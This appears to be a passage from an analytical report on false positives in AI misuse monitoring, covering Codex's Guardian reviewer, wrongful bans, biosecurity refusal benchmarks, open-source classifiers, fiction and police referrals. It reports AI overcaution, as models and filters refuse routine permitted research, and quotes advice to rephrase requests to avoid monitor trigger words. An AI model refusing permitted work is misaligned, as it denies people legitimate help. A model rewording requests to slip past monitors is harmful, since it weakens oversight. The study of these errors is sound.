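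Complaints continued after February. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's blog post from April, Vaughan (2026) counts dozens of false-positive reports on Codex's public bug tracker. In *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, Vaughan (2026) still described false positives as "a live issue" in late August. A few dozen reports about such a large product show that the problem exists and lasted for months, but not how often it occurs.

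### The Codex "Guardian" change of July 2026

Codex has a second reviewer, an AI agent called Guardian. When the coding agent proposes an action that needs approval, Guardian can read the proposal and allow or deny it. A written prompt describes what Guardian should look for.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line program with a new Guardian prompt. Vaughan reports in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* that Guardian then began to treat ordinary code pushes as data theft. A push uploads a developer's changes to a shared store of code, and programmers do it many times a day. He also reports that Guardian mistook publishing software packages for an attack on other people's software, and routine password changes for credential theft.

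OpenAI withdrew the prompt on 13 July in version 0.144.2. The release note, as Vaughan quotes it, describes restoring the earlier review policy after "a prompting regression", meaning that a change to the prompt had made things worse. This confirms the fault and the repair but doesn't mention code pushes. For that detail Vaughan cites the release notes of 9 July, which predate users' discovery of the fault, so the claim rests on his word. He doesn't say how many users were affected.

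A Guardian denial is less severe than a ban. OpenAI explains that Codex gives the coding agent the reason for the denial and instructs it not to seek the same result another way. Codex stops the current task after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. OpenAI documents no penalty for the account. Vaughan notes that trusted access does not cover Guardian, so it did not protect verified security professionals from these denials.

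Developers routinely push code to a private repository at the end of the day, but the same command is also a convenient way to steal an employer's code. To tell the two apart, a reviewer has to know who owns the code and who controls the repository it is going to.

Vaughan advises affected developers to avoid trigger words, for instance by writing "credential-leak issue" instead of "token exfiltration vulnerability". This may help an individual developer keep working in the short term, but attackers can do the same. If enough honest users disguise their requests, the monitor will have less information about every user.

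### What banned users report

Accounts of wrongful bans come almost entirely from the people who lost their accounts. In *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem* (chasepd), a security professional says Anthropic closed their personal account. They had used Claude for code review, bug bounties and Hack the Box, a training site where people break into practice machines. They say Anthropic refunded the subscription but not the prepaid API credit, blocked their phone number and left an appeal unanswered for almost two months. Anthropic's only reply was an automated message that cited violations of its terms of service.

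The writer blames the ban on the security work. But they say they had done the same work for about a year without trouble, so something else must have changed. Anthropic may have tightened a rule or replaced a classifier, or the account may have been used for something the post doesn't mention. The writer also says they could still use Claude through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models, so the ban would have done very little to stop an attacker in their position.

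The second case is odder because the user was a recruiter, not a security worker. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive* (tanwe), the recruiter reports that OpenAI closed their ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". They had been pasting in the résumés of candidates for offensive security jobs, which mentioned "exploit development" and "attack automation". OpenAI rejected the appeal with what the recruiter took to be a standard message. A staff member then replied on the public forum that the case had moved to a support ticket, and closed the thread. The outcome is not public.

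Neither post can prove that its author was innocent or that the named activity caused the ban. Only the company has the conversations, and privacy is a good reason for it not to discuss them publicly. The posts also can't show how common such bans are, because some wrongly banned people never write about it and some people who broke the rules will claim they didn't. A usable estimate would need a random sample of bans, reviewed by people who had no part in the original decisions.

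The reports are still useful as leads. OpenAI could test the recruiter's explanation by running a few hundred penetration testers' résumés through the same classifier and counting the flags.

### Reducing the mistakes

To get better evidence of permission, a company could start by letting customers register the systems they own and prove control of each one, for example by adding a code to the site's records that only the owner could add. A client that hires a tester could register its systems for the tester and set an end date for the permission. The company would then have better evidence than the user's own assurance when a user asks to attack a registered system. Registration would not help with malware analysis, where there may be no target to register, and a thief who took over an account could use its permissions. Vaughan suggests something similar for code, attaching a record of trust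 to each repository.

Narrower rules can reduce the need for such evidence. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* separates work that almost never has a defensive use, such as writing ransomware, from high-risk work that professionals also do. A rule can also depend on what the answer would give the user. Hugging Face's logs were full of malicious commands, but a timeline of the break-in would have helped an attacker much less than a new exploit. A monitor that gave more weight to the answer could have allowed that work, though details such as stolen passwords would still need careful handling.

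When doubt remains, rerouting one request is a much milder step than closing an account. February's experience suggests that the user should be notified immediately and that the rest of the account should stay on its normal model.

The Guardian fault suggests the need for testing on professional work before release. The test set should include the tasks users have complained about, such as code pushes, attack logs and résumés, alongside real attacks that use the same commands. Security experts need to label the cases, but they may disagree on edge cases, according to OpenAI's system card, as quoted in thezvi's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. It makes sense to report those cases separately instead of forcing each into one category.

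The set also has to be large. If a classifier makes no mistakes on *n* independent harmless cases, the company can be 95% confident that the classifier's false positive rate on such cases is below about 3/*n*. So 3,000 cases without a mistake support a claim of less than 0.1%. That rate is still too high for heavy users, and a claim of less than 0.01% would take 30,000 cases. Thousands of near-identical prompts from one tester would not count as independent. Few companies will have that many varied professional cases, so it is safer to run a new classifier on a small share of users first, record its verdicts without enforcing them, and have people check a sample.

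## Telling biological research from weapons work

A penetration tester can show a contract from the target's owner, but a virologist usually has no equivalent, because nobody owns a virus the way a company owns its servers. A university safety committee may approve an experiment and a government may license the laboratory, but neither can consent for everyone who would be at risk if the organism escaped or somebody else copied the method.

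Researchers who answer honestly about the purpose of their work may still be wrong. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who misused Claude, cites the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons program with thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science, because nobody had told them the program's goal.

The methods also overlap. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* points out that methods for making vaccines can also be used to engineer and produce dangerous viruses. Research on how a pathogen will evolve helps health authorities prepare, but it could also reveal gaps in people's immunity.

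Security work has a similar overlap, but the worst outcome there is usually much smaller. A break-in harms a company and its customers, while an engineered epidemic could kill people all over the world. The rule for weighing the two mistakes therefore justifies blocking answers to biology questions at a much lower probability of misuse. The extra blocks improve safety only to the extent that they stop dangerous requests.

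### When the wording and the hazard point in opposite directions

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in July on AI agents, which can open files and run analyses as well as answer questions. A team of 14 specialists wrote 107 tasks and reviewed them for accuracy. The 61 "Routine" tasks adapt analyses from published research, and each cites a paper in which the task would have been relevant. The 46 "Red-Team" tasks are fictional and look like ordinary research, but each has an attached file containing a hazard that an agent can find only by analysing the data.

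In one published pair of tasks, the routine task asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The hazardous task asks for help producing an unnamed protein, which can be identified as a toxin only from the attached file. A filter that searches the text of requests for the word "toxin" might therefore flag only the routine one.

Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 pairings of a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each pairing attempted every task three times, making 5,136 runs in total, and 4,627 of those produced a verdict. A program first identified the runs that the provider's filter had blocked by looking for the distinctive message each provider returns. For the rest, another model read the full record and judged whether the agent had declined. Any attempt at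 an answer counted as acceptance, so the refusal rates don't measure how good the help was.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every pairing refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the agent could reason about the task. OpenAI's filter, for instance, blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, while the model itself declined only another 4%.

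If a filter refuses a larger share of harmless requests than of hazardous ones, a company that investigated the refused users first would find fewer dangerous users than if it had picked users at random. Suppose 1 request in 100 is hazardous, and the filter refuses 40% of the harmless requests and 30% of the hazardous ones (these numbers are invented). Out of 10,000 requests, it refuses 3,960 harmless ones and 30 hazardous ones. Only 0.75% of the refused requests are hazardous, compared with 1% of all requests.

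Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals depend more on surface wording than on the biology. They cite a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates across the 16 pairings, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is weak evidence by itself, because making even a good filter more cautious would raise both rates. The higher refusal rate on harmless tasks is much better evidence, because a system that distinguished tasks by their biology should refuse harmless ones less often.

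The test exaggerates the problem in one respect. Its routine tasks use many words like "pathogen", while the specialists wrote the hazardous ones to avoid such terms. In everyday traffic, alarming words and real hazards presumably occur together more often. The benchmark shows how safeguards handle careful attackers and researchers with alarming subjects, but it doesn't measure their error rate for biologists in general.

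It also matters who chose the tasks. The team works mainly at LatchBio and American Wetware, which would both gain from AI agents that interrupt biologists less. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a senior member of the team, describes his daily experience with frontier AI as "one of frustration". The team has published only two of the tasks, for sensible security reasons, so outsiders can't check whether the rest are as harmless or as hazardous as it believes.

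### Whether better reasoning would help

One possible remedy is to let the agent study the request before anything blocks it. Wintermute and colleagues tried this by asking agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13% when they were given the tasks to do. The team calls this result preliminary because the filters still blocked so many runs that few actual judgements were left.

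The improvement also came with more refusals of routine tasks. In one harness, GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of them, compared with 4% when it was simply asked to do the work. The grading differed between the two versions, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a model that has just been told to look for danger may well see it in harmless work too.

Other evidence suggests that models can sometimes recognize a harmful request despite its harmless wording. *ABC-Bench* (2026) includes a task whose prompt deliberately conceals its harmful purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time. The two Claude models also refused more than half of the attempts at another task, so some of their success could come from general caution. But they accepted every attempt at a third task, on laboratory robots.

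Changing only the subject of a task shows more clearly what triggers a refusal. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) does this with 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions. One task, for example, is to design a protein that binds to a human receptor, a tuberculosis protein or a bacterial toxin. Across 19 models, refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, and the provider was a strong predictor of refusal.

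Weidener and colleagues work at Applied Scientific Intelligence and had encountered such refusals themselves, so they too have an interest in the result. They score models on how well refusals separate the riskier subjects from the benign ones. Grok 4.20 did best, although it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. But a high score isn't clearly good, because a model can get one by refusing defensive work on dangerous organisms. Someone who wants a protein that binds to a toxin, for example, is quite likely to be developing a treatment.

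### Disagreement about what counts as a mistake

SecureBio, an organization that works on preventing biological catastrophes, got a much more favorable result for the strictest models. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe its benchmark of 542 questions, which 15 specialists wrote by hand and approved over three rounds of review. They divided the questions into three sets:

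- 249 questions about the most dangerous knowledge, which models should refuse to answer for everyone apart from a few vetted safety testers.
- 149 questions about legitimate research that someone could exploit, which models should refuse for the public but answer for verified scientists.
- 144 questions about harmless biology, including basic facts about risky subjects, which models should always answer.

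Marshall and colleagues put each question to 52 models ten times. They counted blocks by a provider's filter as refusals, and a panel of three AI models judged the other responses by majority vote. On the 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the public, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, the lowest share, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Their mistaken refusals were concentrated among harmless questions about risky subjects.

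Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about 24% of BioTIER's harmless questions and 96% of its hazardous ones. BioTIER's questions state their subject in the text, whereas BioSecBench-Refusal puts the hazard in a file. The models seem fairly good at recognizing dangerous questions but poor at recognizing when an ordinary question serves a dangerous project. BioTIER's harmless questions are also shorter and more conceptual on average than its hazardous ones, which may make the two easier to tell apart.

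The two benchmarks also set different standards for what the public should get. BioTIER counts a refusal as correct on its 149 questions about legitimate but exploitable research, which make up 37% of the questions that should be refused under its scoring. A working virologist without special access would see many of those refusals as wrongful. BioSecBench-Refusal draws its routine tasks from published research and treats refusing them as a drawback, though its team accepts that some developers may choose to refuse them anyway. A company could therefore look well calibrated on BioTIER and far too strict on BioSecBench-Refusal with the same model.

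SecureBio, whose purpose is biosecurity, has different interests from LatchBio. Two grant-makers, Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving, funded the benchmark, and several AI companies helped with development costs. Marshall and colleagues state that the funders had no role in the questions, the analysis or the manuscript. They don't name the AI companies, so readers can't tell whether any of those companies made the models tested.

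Scores like these go out of date quickly. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July, weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous questions had risen by 28 percentage points, GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15, Grok 4.20's had fallen by 12, and Claude Opus 4.8's had not changed. A researcher could lose help halfway through a project because a provider adjusted its filter. Strict refusal was still far from universal by the end of the year. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Beam model refused 64.6% of the same hazardous questions, the second-highest rate among 13 models.

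### Testing the classifiers alone

When a commercial provider blocks a request, outsiders can't tell which part of its system blocked it. LatchBio therefore tested six classifiers that anyone can download for its paper *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*. It took 33 hazardous and 40 routine tasks from BioSecBench-Refusal, pasted the contents of each attached file into the request, ran every classifier three times, and used the majority verdict. The table shows the four classifiers for which LatchBio reports both kinds of mistake, missing hazardous tasks and flagging routine ones.

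| Classifier | Hazardous tasks caught | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, strictest setting | 24% | More than 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Llama Guard 4 had the best overall score, with 58% of its verdicts correct. A program that approved everything would have scored 55% on this set, since 40 of the 73 tasks were harmless. Shieldstral, a new classifier from the French company Mistral, did worse than chance at ranking the tasks by risk. Given one hazardous and one harmless task at random, it rated the hazardous one as riskier only about 41% of the time, so changing its threshold would not have fixed the problem.

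The classifiers' stated reasons support the idea that they react to vocabulary. Five of the six refused a project on mosquitoes for malaria control, and four refused a diagnostic test for Ebola. One classifier, Qwen3Guard, labelled the mosquito project "Sexual Content". Llama Guard 4 applied its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to legitimate research and 3 times to the hazardous tasks. It caught most of the hazardous tasks under a category for abuse of computer code, apparently because they contained scripts or data files.

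A classifier that is right for such a reason will fail when circumstances change. Llama Guard 4 might well let the same plan through if an attacker described it without attaching a script.

These results are weak evidence of how the private classifiers at Anthropic or OpenAI perform. Most of the six filters tested are general-purpose, and only Llama Guard 4 explicitly lists biological weapons among the things it should catch. The tasks also come from the same company and the same benchmark as the July results, so the test doesn't independently confirm those results. LatchBio's overall score for Nemotron, about 28%, also looks wrong, because Nemotron accepted 88% of the harmless tasks, which alone would give it 48%.

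### A Lassa vaccine project in Nigeria

Lassa fever, a sometimes fatal viral disease, has recently surged again in Nigeria, and the federal government called on researchers to develop vaccines. One scientist who responded runs a laboratory there that builds vaccines from bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The scientist planned to use the genomes of local Lassa strains to choose viral fragments that could train the immune system, then attach them to harmless phages.

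The scientist asked three AI systems for guidance. By the scientist's account, ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese system, discussed the science and helped design the fragments. The laboratory is now ready to attach the fragments to phages and test the result. The scientist supports safeguards in principle but asks what these achieved, given that another system supplied the help.

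This is only one account, and it leaves out the prompts, replies, dates and model versions, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT and Claude withheld a few details or most of the design. Nobody has yet shown that DeepSeek's fragments work, so the restrictions could have prevented a vaccine or only wasted a few hours. The account also doesn't show how often other vaccine researchers meet the same problem.

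The pattern is still plausible. In BioTIER, a DeepSeek model refused least and Claude models refused most. Lassa virus also requires the highest level of laboratory containment, which would put it in the riskiest of RefusalBench's three groups whatever the scientist's purpose. If filters respond to the names of dangerous pathogens, they especially hinder scientists in the countries where those pathogens make people ill, because those scientists have the most reason to study them.

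### The researchers Anthropic banned

Anthropic's September report describes the opposite problem, in which scientists used Claude for work that might contribute to weapons. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries.

| Research | What Anthropic observed | What Claude did |
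|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | A grant application for work at a military institute, sent through a platform that hid where its users were | A classifier blocked the application; Claude later helped edit related research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Thousands of messages from a researcher who hid their location and probably had access to virus samples | Two weaker models helped, mainly with data analysis and study design |
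| Immune evasion by relatives of smallpox | A grant application for a state-linked laboratory, sent through an account that resold access | Claude Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour |
| Compounds from animal venoms | A state-supported program with a stated medical goal | Helped largely without interruption |
| Redesigned toxins | A state program whose researcher wanted the toxins described vaguely in progress reports | Helped largely without interruption |

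Anthropic's strongest evidence is about how these people got access. They disguised their location to use Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. That breaks Anthropic's rules whatever the research was for, and the company gives it as the reason for the bans in the venom and toxin cases. On Anthropic's account, those bans were not wrongful even if all the scientists were working on medicines.

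Anthropic has not established that any of the scientists was working on a weapon. The report says of them, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that their names were withheld partly because of this uncertainty. In the bird flu case, Anthropic infers from data labels and descriptions that the laboratory work was real. That is evidence of risky research, but similar research can help health authorities recognize a dangerous strain early.

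The secrecy is weaker evidence of bad intentions than it may seem. Any scientist in an unsupported country, including a vaccine developer, has to hide their location to use Claude. The first platform also used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, as the Nigerian scientist did by hand. Deliberately vague descriptions of toxins are more suspicious, but they could have an innocent explanation, such as a wish to keep unpublished work confidential.

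In a separate 30-day search of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. So even in a group selected for its affiliations, affiliation alone would have been a poor reason to treat someone as a weapons developer.

In three of the five projects, Claude did much of the work and Anthropic banned the accounts afterwards. Press summaries can give the impression that the company's safeguards stopped all five. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that the company "voluntarily blocked five concerning chats". Anthropic explains that it designed its classifier to keep novices from recreating known weapons, not to judge new research by experts. It also uses these cases to argue for keeping more user data and restricting advanced biology to verified users. Outsiders can't examine the conversations,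 so they should bear in mind the company's interest in promoting these policies.

### How many false positives to accept

The arguments for accepting more mistakes in biology are the size of the possible harm and the growing capability of AI models. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers lower barriers for inexperienced people the most immediate risk, and AI-assisted design of pathogens the gravest long-term one. Anthropic has argued that AI, unlike a website, can help in real time when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. All the models tested in *ABC-Bench* beat the median human expert on its three tasks.

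Benchmarks may overstate how much AI helps people in a laboratory. In a randomized trial by Marshall and colleagues, novices attempted laboratory procedures relevant to virology, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without. The AI group did not do significantly better overall, although it showed signs of progress on individual steps. But so many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could have missed a real effect, and today's models are more capable. A cautious company could therefore reasonably act before there is proof that AI makes a difference in the laboratory.

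Caution also burdens people who don't work in laboratories. An anonymous biologist, writing in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, complained that Fable 5's launch safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Someone worried about an epidemic might accept these refusals, since a student can use a textbook instead.

Even when the possible harm is large, accepting more false positives is justified only if the filter also catches more real misuse. A filter that reacts to the word "Ebola" blocks work on a diagnostic test but misses an unnamed toxin in a data file. Lowering its threshold mostly blocks more diagnostic work. Even a correct refusal prevents little if another model will answer, and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous questions. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether those answers were accurate, so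 some may not help an attacker.

This objection is stronger against some blocks than others. A skilled attacker can avoid alarming words, but a novice may not know which words are alarming or how to describe the project without them. BioTIER suggests that the strictest models reliably refuse such plain requests. The bird flu case suggests that refusals can have some value against experts too. Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher from using its stronger models, and the company estimates that the two weaker ones gave limited help. The researcher could still have gone to a strong model from another company.

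Accepting many false positives therefore makes sense for a narrow set of plainly dangerous subjects, where a refusal has a real chance of stopping a novice. The case for blocking everything that mentions a pathogen is much weaker. For work near the boundary, a company would learn more by checking the attached data, looking at the whole project or verifying the scientist.

Tightening a filter doesn't have to hurt researchers much. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of BioTIER's hazardous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. A company can run the same comparison before it releases a stricter filter, using real research tasks and disguised hazards as well as plain questions. If refusals rise only on the harmless tasks, the danger of an epidemic doesn't justify the change.

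## Judging fiction and sensitive questions without silencing lawful users

A vaccine researcher can name a laboratory or an employer for a company to check, but someone writing a first novel usually has neither, so the company has almost no way to verify the writer's stated purpose.

Writers and scholars can trigger monitoring in the course of normal work. A crime novelist may spend months working with a chatbot on a first-person narrator who kills people and chooses his victims. A journalist covering a shooting may paste in the gunman's manifesto and ask how he got his weapons. A scholar of extremism may upload thousands of recruitment posts to sort them by theme, and a survivor of abuse may want help with a memoir. In each case the classifier receives text full of violence or abuse.

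Watching for patterns over time can make the problem worse. OpenAI says its work on gradually emerging risks currently focuses on self-harm and harm to others, which are also common subjects in fiction. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when a user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. A novelist who spends six months revising the same murder scene could easily look fixated.

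### Why "it is fiction" settles little

Anyone can say that a question is for a novel. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask a chatbot how a character would build a pipe bomb, and all of them say it is for a story. Of these, 998 are telling the truth and two are planning an attack. The claim is almost always true, but it doesn't help a reviewer find the two attackers, because everyone makes it. A reviewer who believes everyone will miss both attackers, and the reviewer can't fix that by rejecting the claim outright without treating 998 honest people as liars.

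A more useful question is what the answer would give to someone who was lying. A bomb-making scene needs the character's fear and clumsiness but not working quantities and wiring, so the model can write the scene and leave out whatever would be useful outside the story. OpenAI similarly says ChatGPT should discuss factual, historical and educational questions about violence without giving detailed operational instructions.

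This compromise suits novelists better than journalists. A reader won't notice if a fictional bomb couldn't explode, but a reporter who wants to know whether a suspect's bomb could have exploded needs the real details. The compromise should not hinder the scholar with the recruitment posts, because a list of themes would not help an attacker. A monitor that gave enough weight to the answer could let the work through, as with Hugging Face's attack logs.

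Closing an account or calling the police requires evidence about the person. The plot of a novel provides little, because a fictional murder often has a target, a weapon and a date. Links to the user's own life are more worrying, such as a real neighbor's name, a gun the user claims to have bought, or a message in which the user leaves the story and talks about their own plans for tomorrow. A reviewer can find these only by reading well beyond the flagged passage.

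### What the companies allow in fiction

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all leave room for dark fiction, but none lets a user lift every restriction by calling something a story.

| Company | Room for fiction | Limits that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Clearly disclosed fiction, parody and satire may use fake personas | Explicit sex, sexualized minors, glorified graphic violence |
| OpenAI | Users may discuss violence in fictional and historical ways | Operational instructions, sexualized minors, reconstructions of past mass attacks |
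| Google | The company may make exceptions for artistic, educational, documentary or scientific work | Exceptions are at Google's discretion |

The Anthropic entries come from the version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026. It bans depictions of sex acts with no exception for literature, so a novelist who asks Claude for an explicit love scene breaks the rules even if the book is serious. Its ban on glorifying graphic violence is harder to apply, because a war novel's narrator may glorify violence that the author condemns.

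The same version bans "sustained and needless" cruelty toward Anthropic's models, which might worry someone who writes torture scenes with Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that Anthropic says the rule doesn't cover dark creative themes, or model testing and research. Anthropic expects to enforce it mainly by letting Claude end the conversation.

Google's exception is in its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, revised in December 2024. Its wording is the broadest of the three, but a writer can't know in advance whether Google will grant the exception.

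Anthropic's surveillance rules make an exception for journalists, but only if they don't use Claude for the purposes those rules prohibit. One prohibited purpose is tracking a person's online activities without consent, which investigative reporters sometimes do to public officials, so the exception protects them less than it first appears to. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic also removed journalism from its list of high-risk uses in November. That list imposes duties such as expert review and telling people that AI was involved, so the change doesn't make a classifier less likely to flag a reporter.

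OpenAI has gone furthest in disregarding why users ask. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", even where the detail is available elsewhere online. ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack, including how the attacker got the weapons, or compare in detail the harm done by different attacks. Users can still ask about warning signs and the effects on victims.

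This rule helps honest users because nobody has to prove that they are a scholar, and a refused user loses only an answer. But a criminologist who compares attacks to find out which gun laws might have prevented them loses help with a central part of the work. OpenAI wants to avoid adding to attackers' notoriety. That is a reasonable aim for a public chatbot, but a weaker reason to refuse a researcher whose results will appear in a journal.

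### What is known about banned writers

No major AI company seems to publish how many writers, journalists or scholars it flags or bans. No case from 2025 or 2026 of a company banning a novelist over fiction seems to have been independently confirmed either. The evidence consists of self-reports, which are as hard to check as the posts by banned security workers. So it is impossible to say whether such bans are rare or just hard to document.

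Some stories of bans are false. A post on X claimed that Anthropic had banned a Claude user, and a screenshot spread of a message saying the user had been "banned and reported to authorities". Anthropic denied it, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic: Viral Claude “Banned and reported to authorities” message isn’t real*. The fake was believable partly because AI companies do ban people and sometimes report them, and few users know how often either happens.

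### When a company goes to the police

Reporting an innocent person to the police can harm them more than any other mistake in misuse monitoring. The company can restore a banned account the next day, but it can't undo a police search or an arrest. Seek Your Sounds reports that OpenAI gives this as one reason for caution, saying over-enforcement can cause distress, for example when police turn up at an account holder's home.

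The companies' criteria depend on the kind of harm:

- **Violence against others.** Before OpenAI decides that a risk is imminent and credible enough to notify the police, it investigates the case using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult ones.
- **Child sexual abuse.** OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse between January and June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic also reports such material, as well as cases where a child may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse.
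- **Self-harm.** OpenAI has said that it does not refer these cases to the police, out of respect for privacy, in a statement quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*.
- **Poisons and biological weapons.** The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT for help with these. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the incidents to the authorities, and no law required it to.

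Anthropic's universal rules for users mention reports to the authorities only for child abuse. Google's general rules on government requests allow it to disclose a user's information when it reasonably believes that doing so could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Neither set of rules makes clear to writers when the company would report violent text.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. In the first half of the year, governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data, plus 28 emergency requests. OpenAI therefore seems to make more referrals to police than it receives requests for content, although the periods differ and a referral may not include a whole conversation.

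OpenAI says its law enforcement referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company didn't disclose how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters, so nobody outside OpenAI can estimate the precision of its referrals. A safety report due in early 2027 will cover the period, but OpenAI has not promised to include those figures.

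OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. Investigators accused him of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic tag and ordered to stay away from the boy. His lawyer says he is not guilty, and no court decision shows whether the referral was a mistake or saved the boy's life.

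The lawyer also argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the procedure was seriously flawed, whatever the truth about this man. In a conversation about a novel, the replies may be the clearest sign that both sides were writing a story. Without them, a paragraph in which a character threatens his son could be mistaken for a real threat.

### How a missed attack lowers the threshold

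OpenAI has confirmed the main facts about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, whose account it closed without telling the police. The RCMP, Canada's national police, confirmed that OpenAI contacted them afterwards, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The provincial government says OpenAI met its officials the day after the shooting, at a previously planned meeting, and did not mention the account. OpenAI asked for a police contact the following day.

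Whether OpenAI's reviewers made a reasonable decision in June 2025 is much less clear. The Wall Street Journal reported that the messages included references to gun violence, but OpenAI had not shared the conversation with the public or the Canadian government by late February, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. British Columbia's privacy commissioner later ordered the company to produce documents about the shooting, and OpenAI is challenging the order, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

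By OpenAI's account, it first loosened its referral criteria before the attack. In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that the change had come "several months ago". A user no longer had to mention a target, means and timing for a case to count as an imminent risk. Global News asked for the exact date, and its article *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reported no answer. If the change came before the attack, OpenAI apparently did not apply the new criteria to accounts it had already closed. Reviewing old bans for violence might have led it to report the shooter's account.

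After the attack, OpenAI promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town (DW). Victims' families had filed seven lawsuits by the end of April, and survivors filed 30 more in September, according to The New York Times (2026). *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province sued as well. All the plaintiffs argue that the company should have gone to the police.

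Pressure also comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a think tank, which found that ChatGPT refused only 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80% for other models. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports these figures secondhand, from evidence to a British public inquiry. They need checking against the original because the article gets the month of the Tumbler Ridge attack wrong.

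A lower reporting threshold can catch more attackers, but it can also get many more innocent people reported. Suppose a company's reviewers find 50 very alarming accounts in a quarter, five of which belong to people planning violence, and 500 moderately alarming ones, also with five planners (again, the numbers are invented). If the company reports only the first group, it reports five planners and 45 innocent people. If it reports both groups, it catches all ten planners but also reports 540 innocent people. The share of reported people who are planning violence falls from 10% to 1.8%.

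Preventing five attacks might well justify those 495 extra reports, especially if the police usually respond with a phone call. But public pressure gives a company little reason to weigh the two fairly. When it misses an attacker, the victims' names are in the news, and they can sue. An innocent novelist who gets a visit from the police may never learn why they came, and probably won't want to tell anyone. So the company hears about nearly all of its worst misses and very few of its wrongful referrals. The lower threshold then applies to every user, including people in countries where a visit from the police is far more dangerous than in Canada.

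A company can correct for this by asking the police what they found and having outsiders review a random sample of referrals. In doubtful cases, it can also take milder steps, such as alerting a friend, which can still do harm but usually much less than sending an armed officer. In April, OpenAI was planning to let adults name a trusted contact it could notify when they might need support.

### How fear spreads beyond the rules

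A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear being watched or punished. Monitoring is meant to stop people from planning murders, but it has a chilling effect if it stops a novelist from writing about one, even if the company would never have acted against the novelist.

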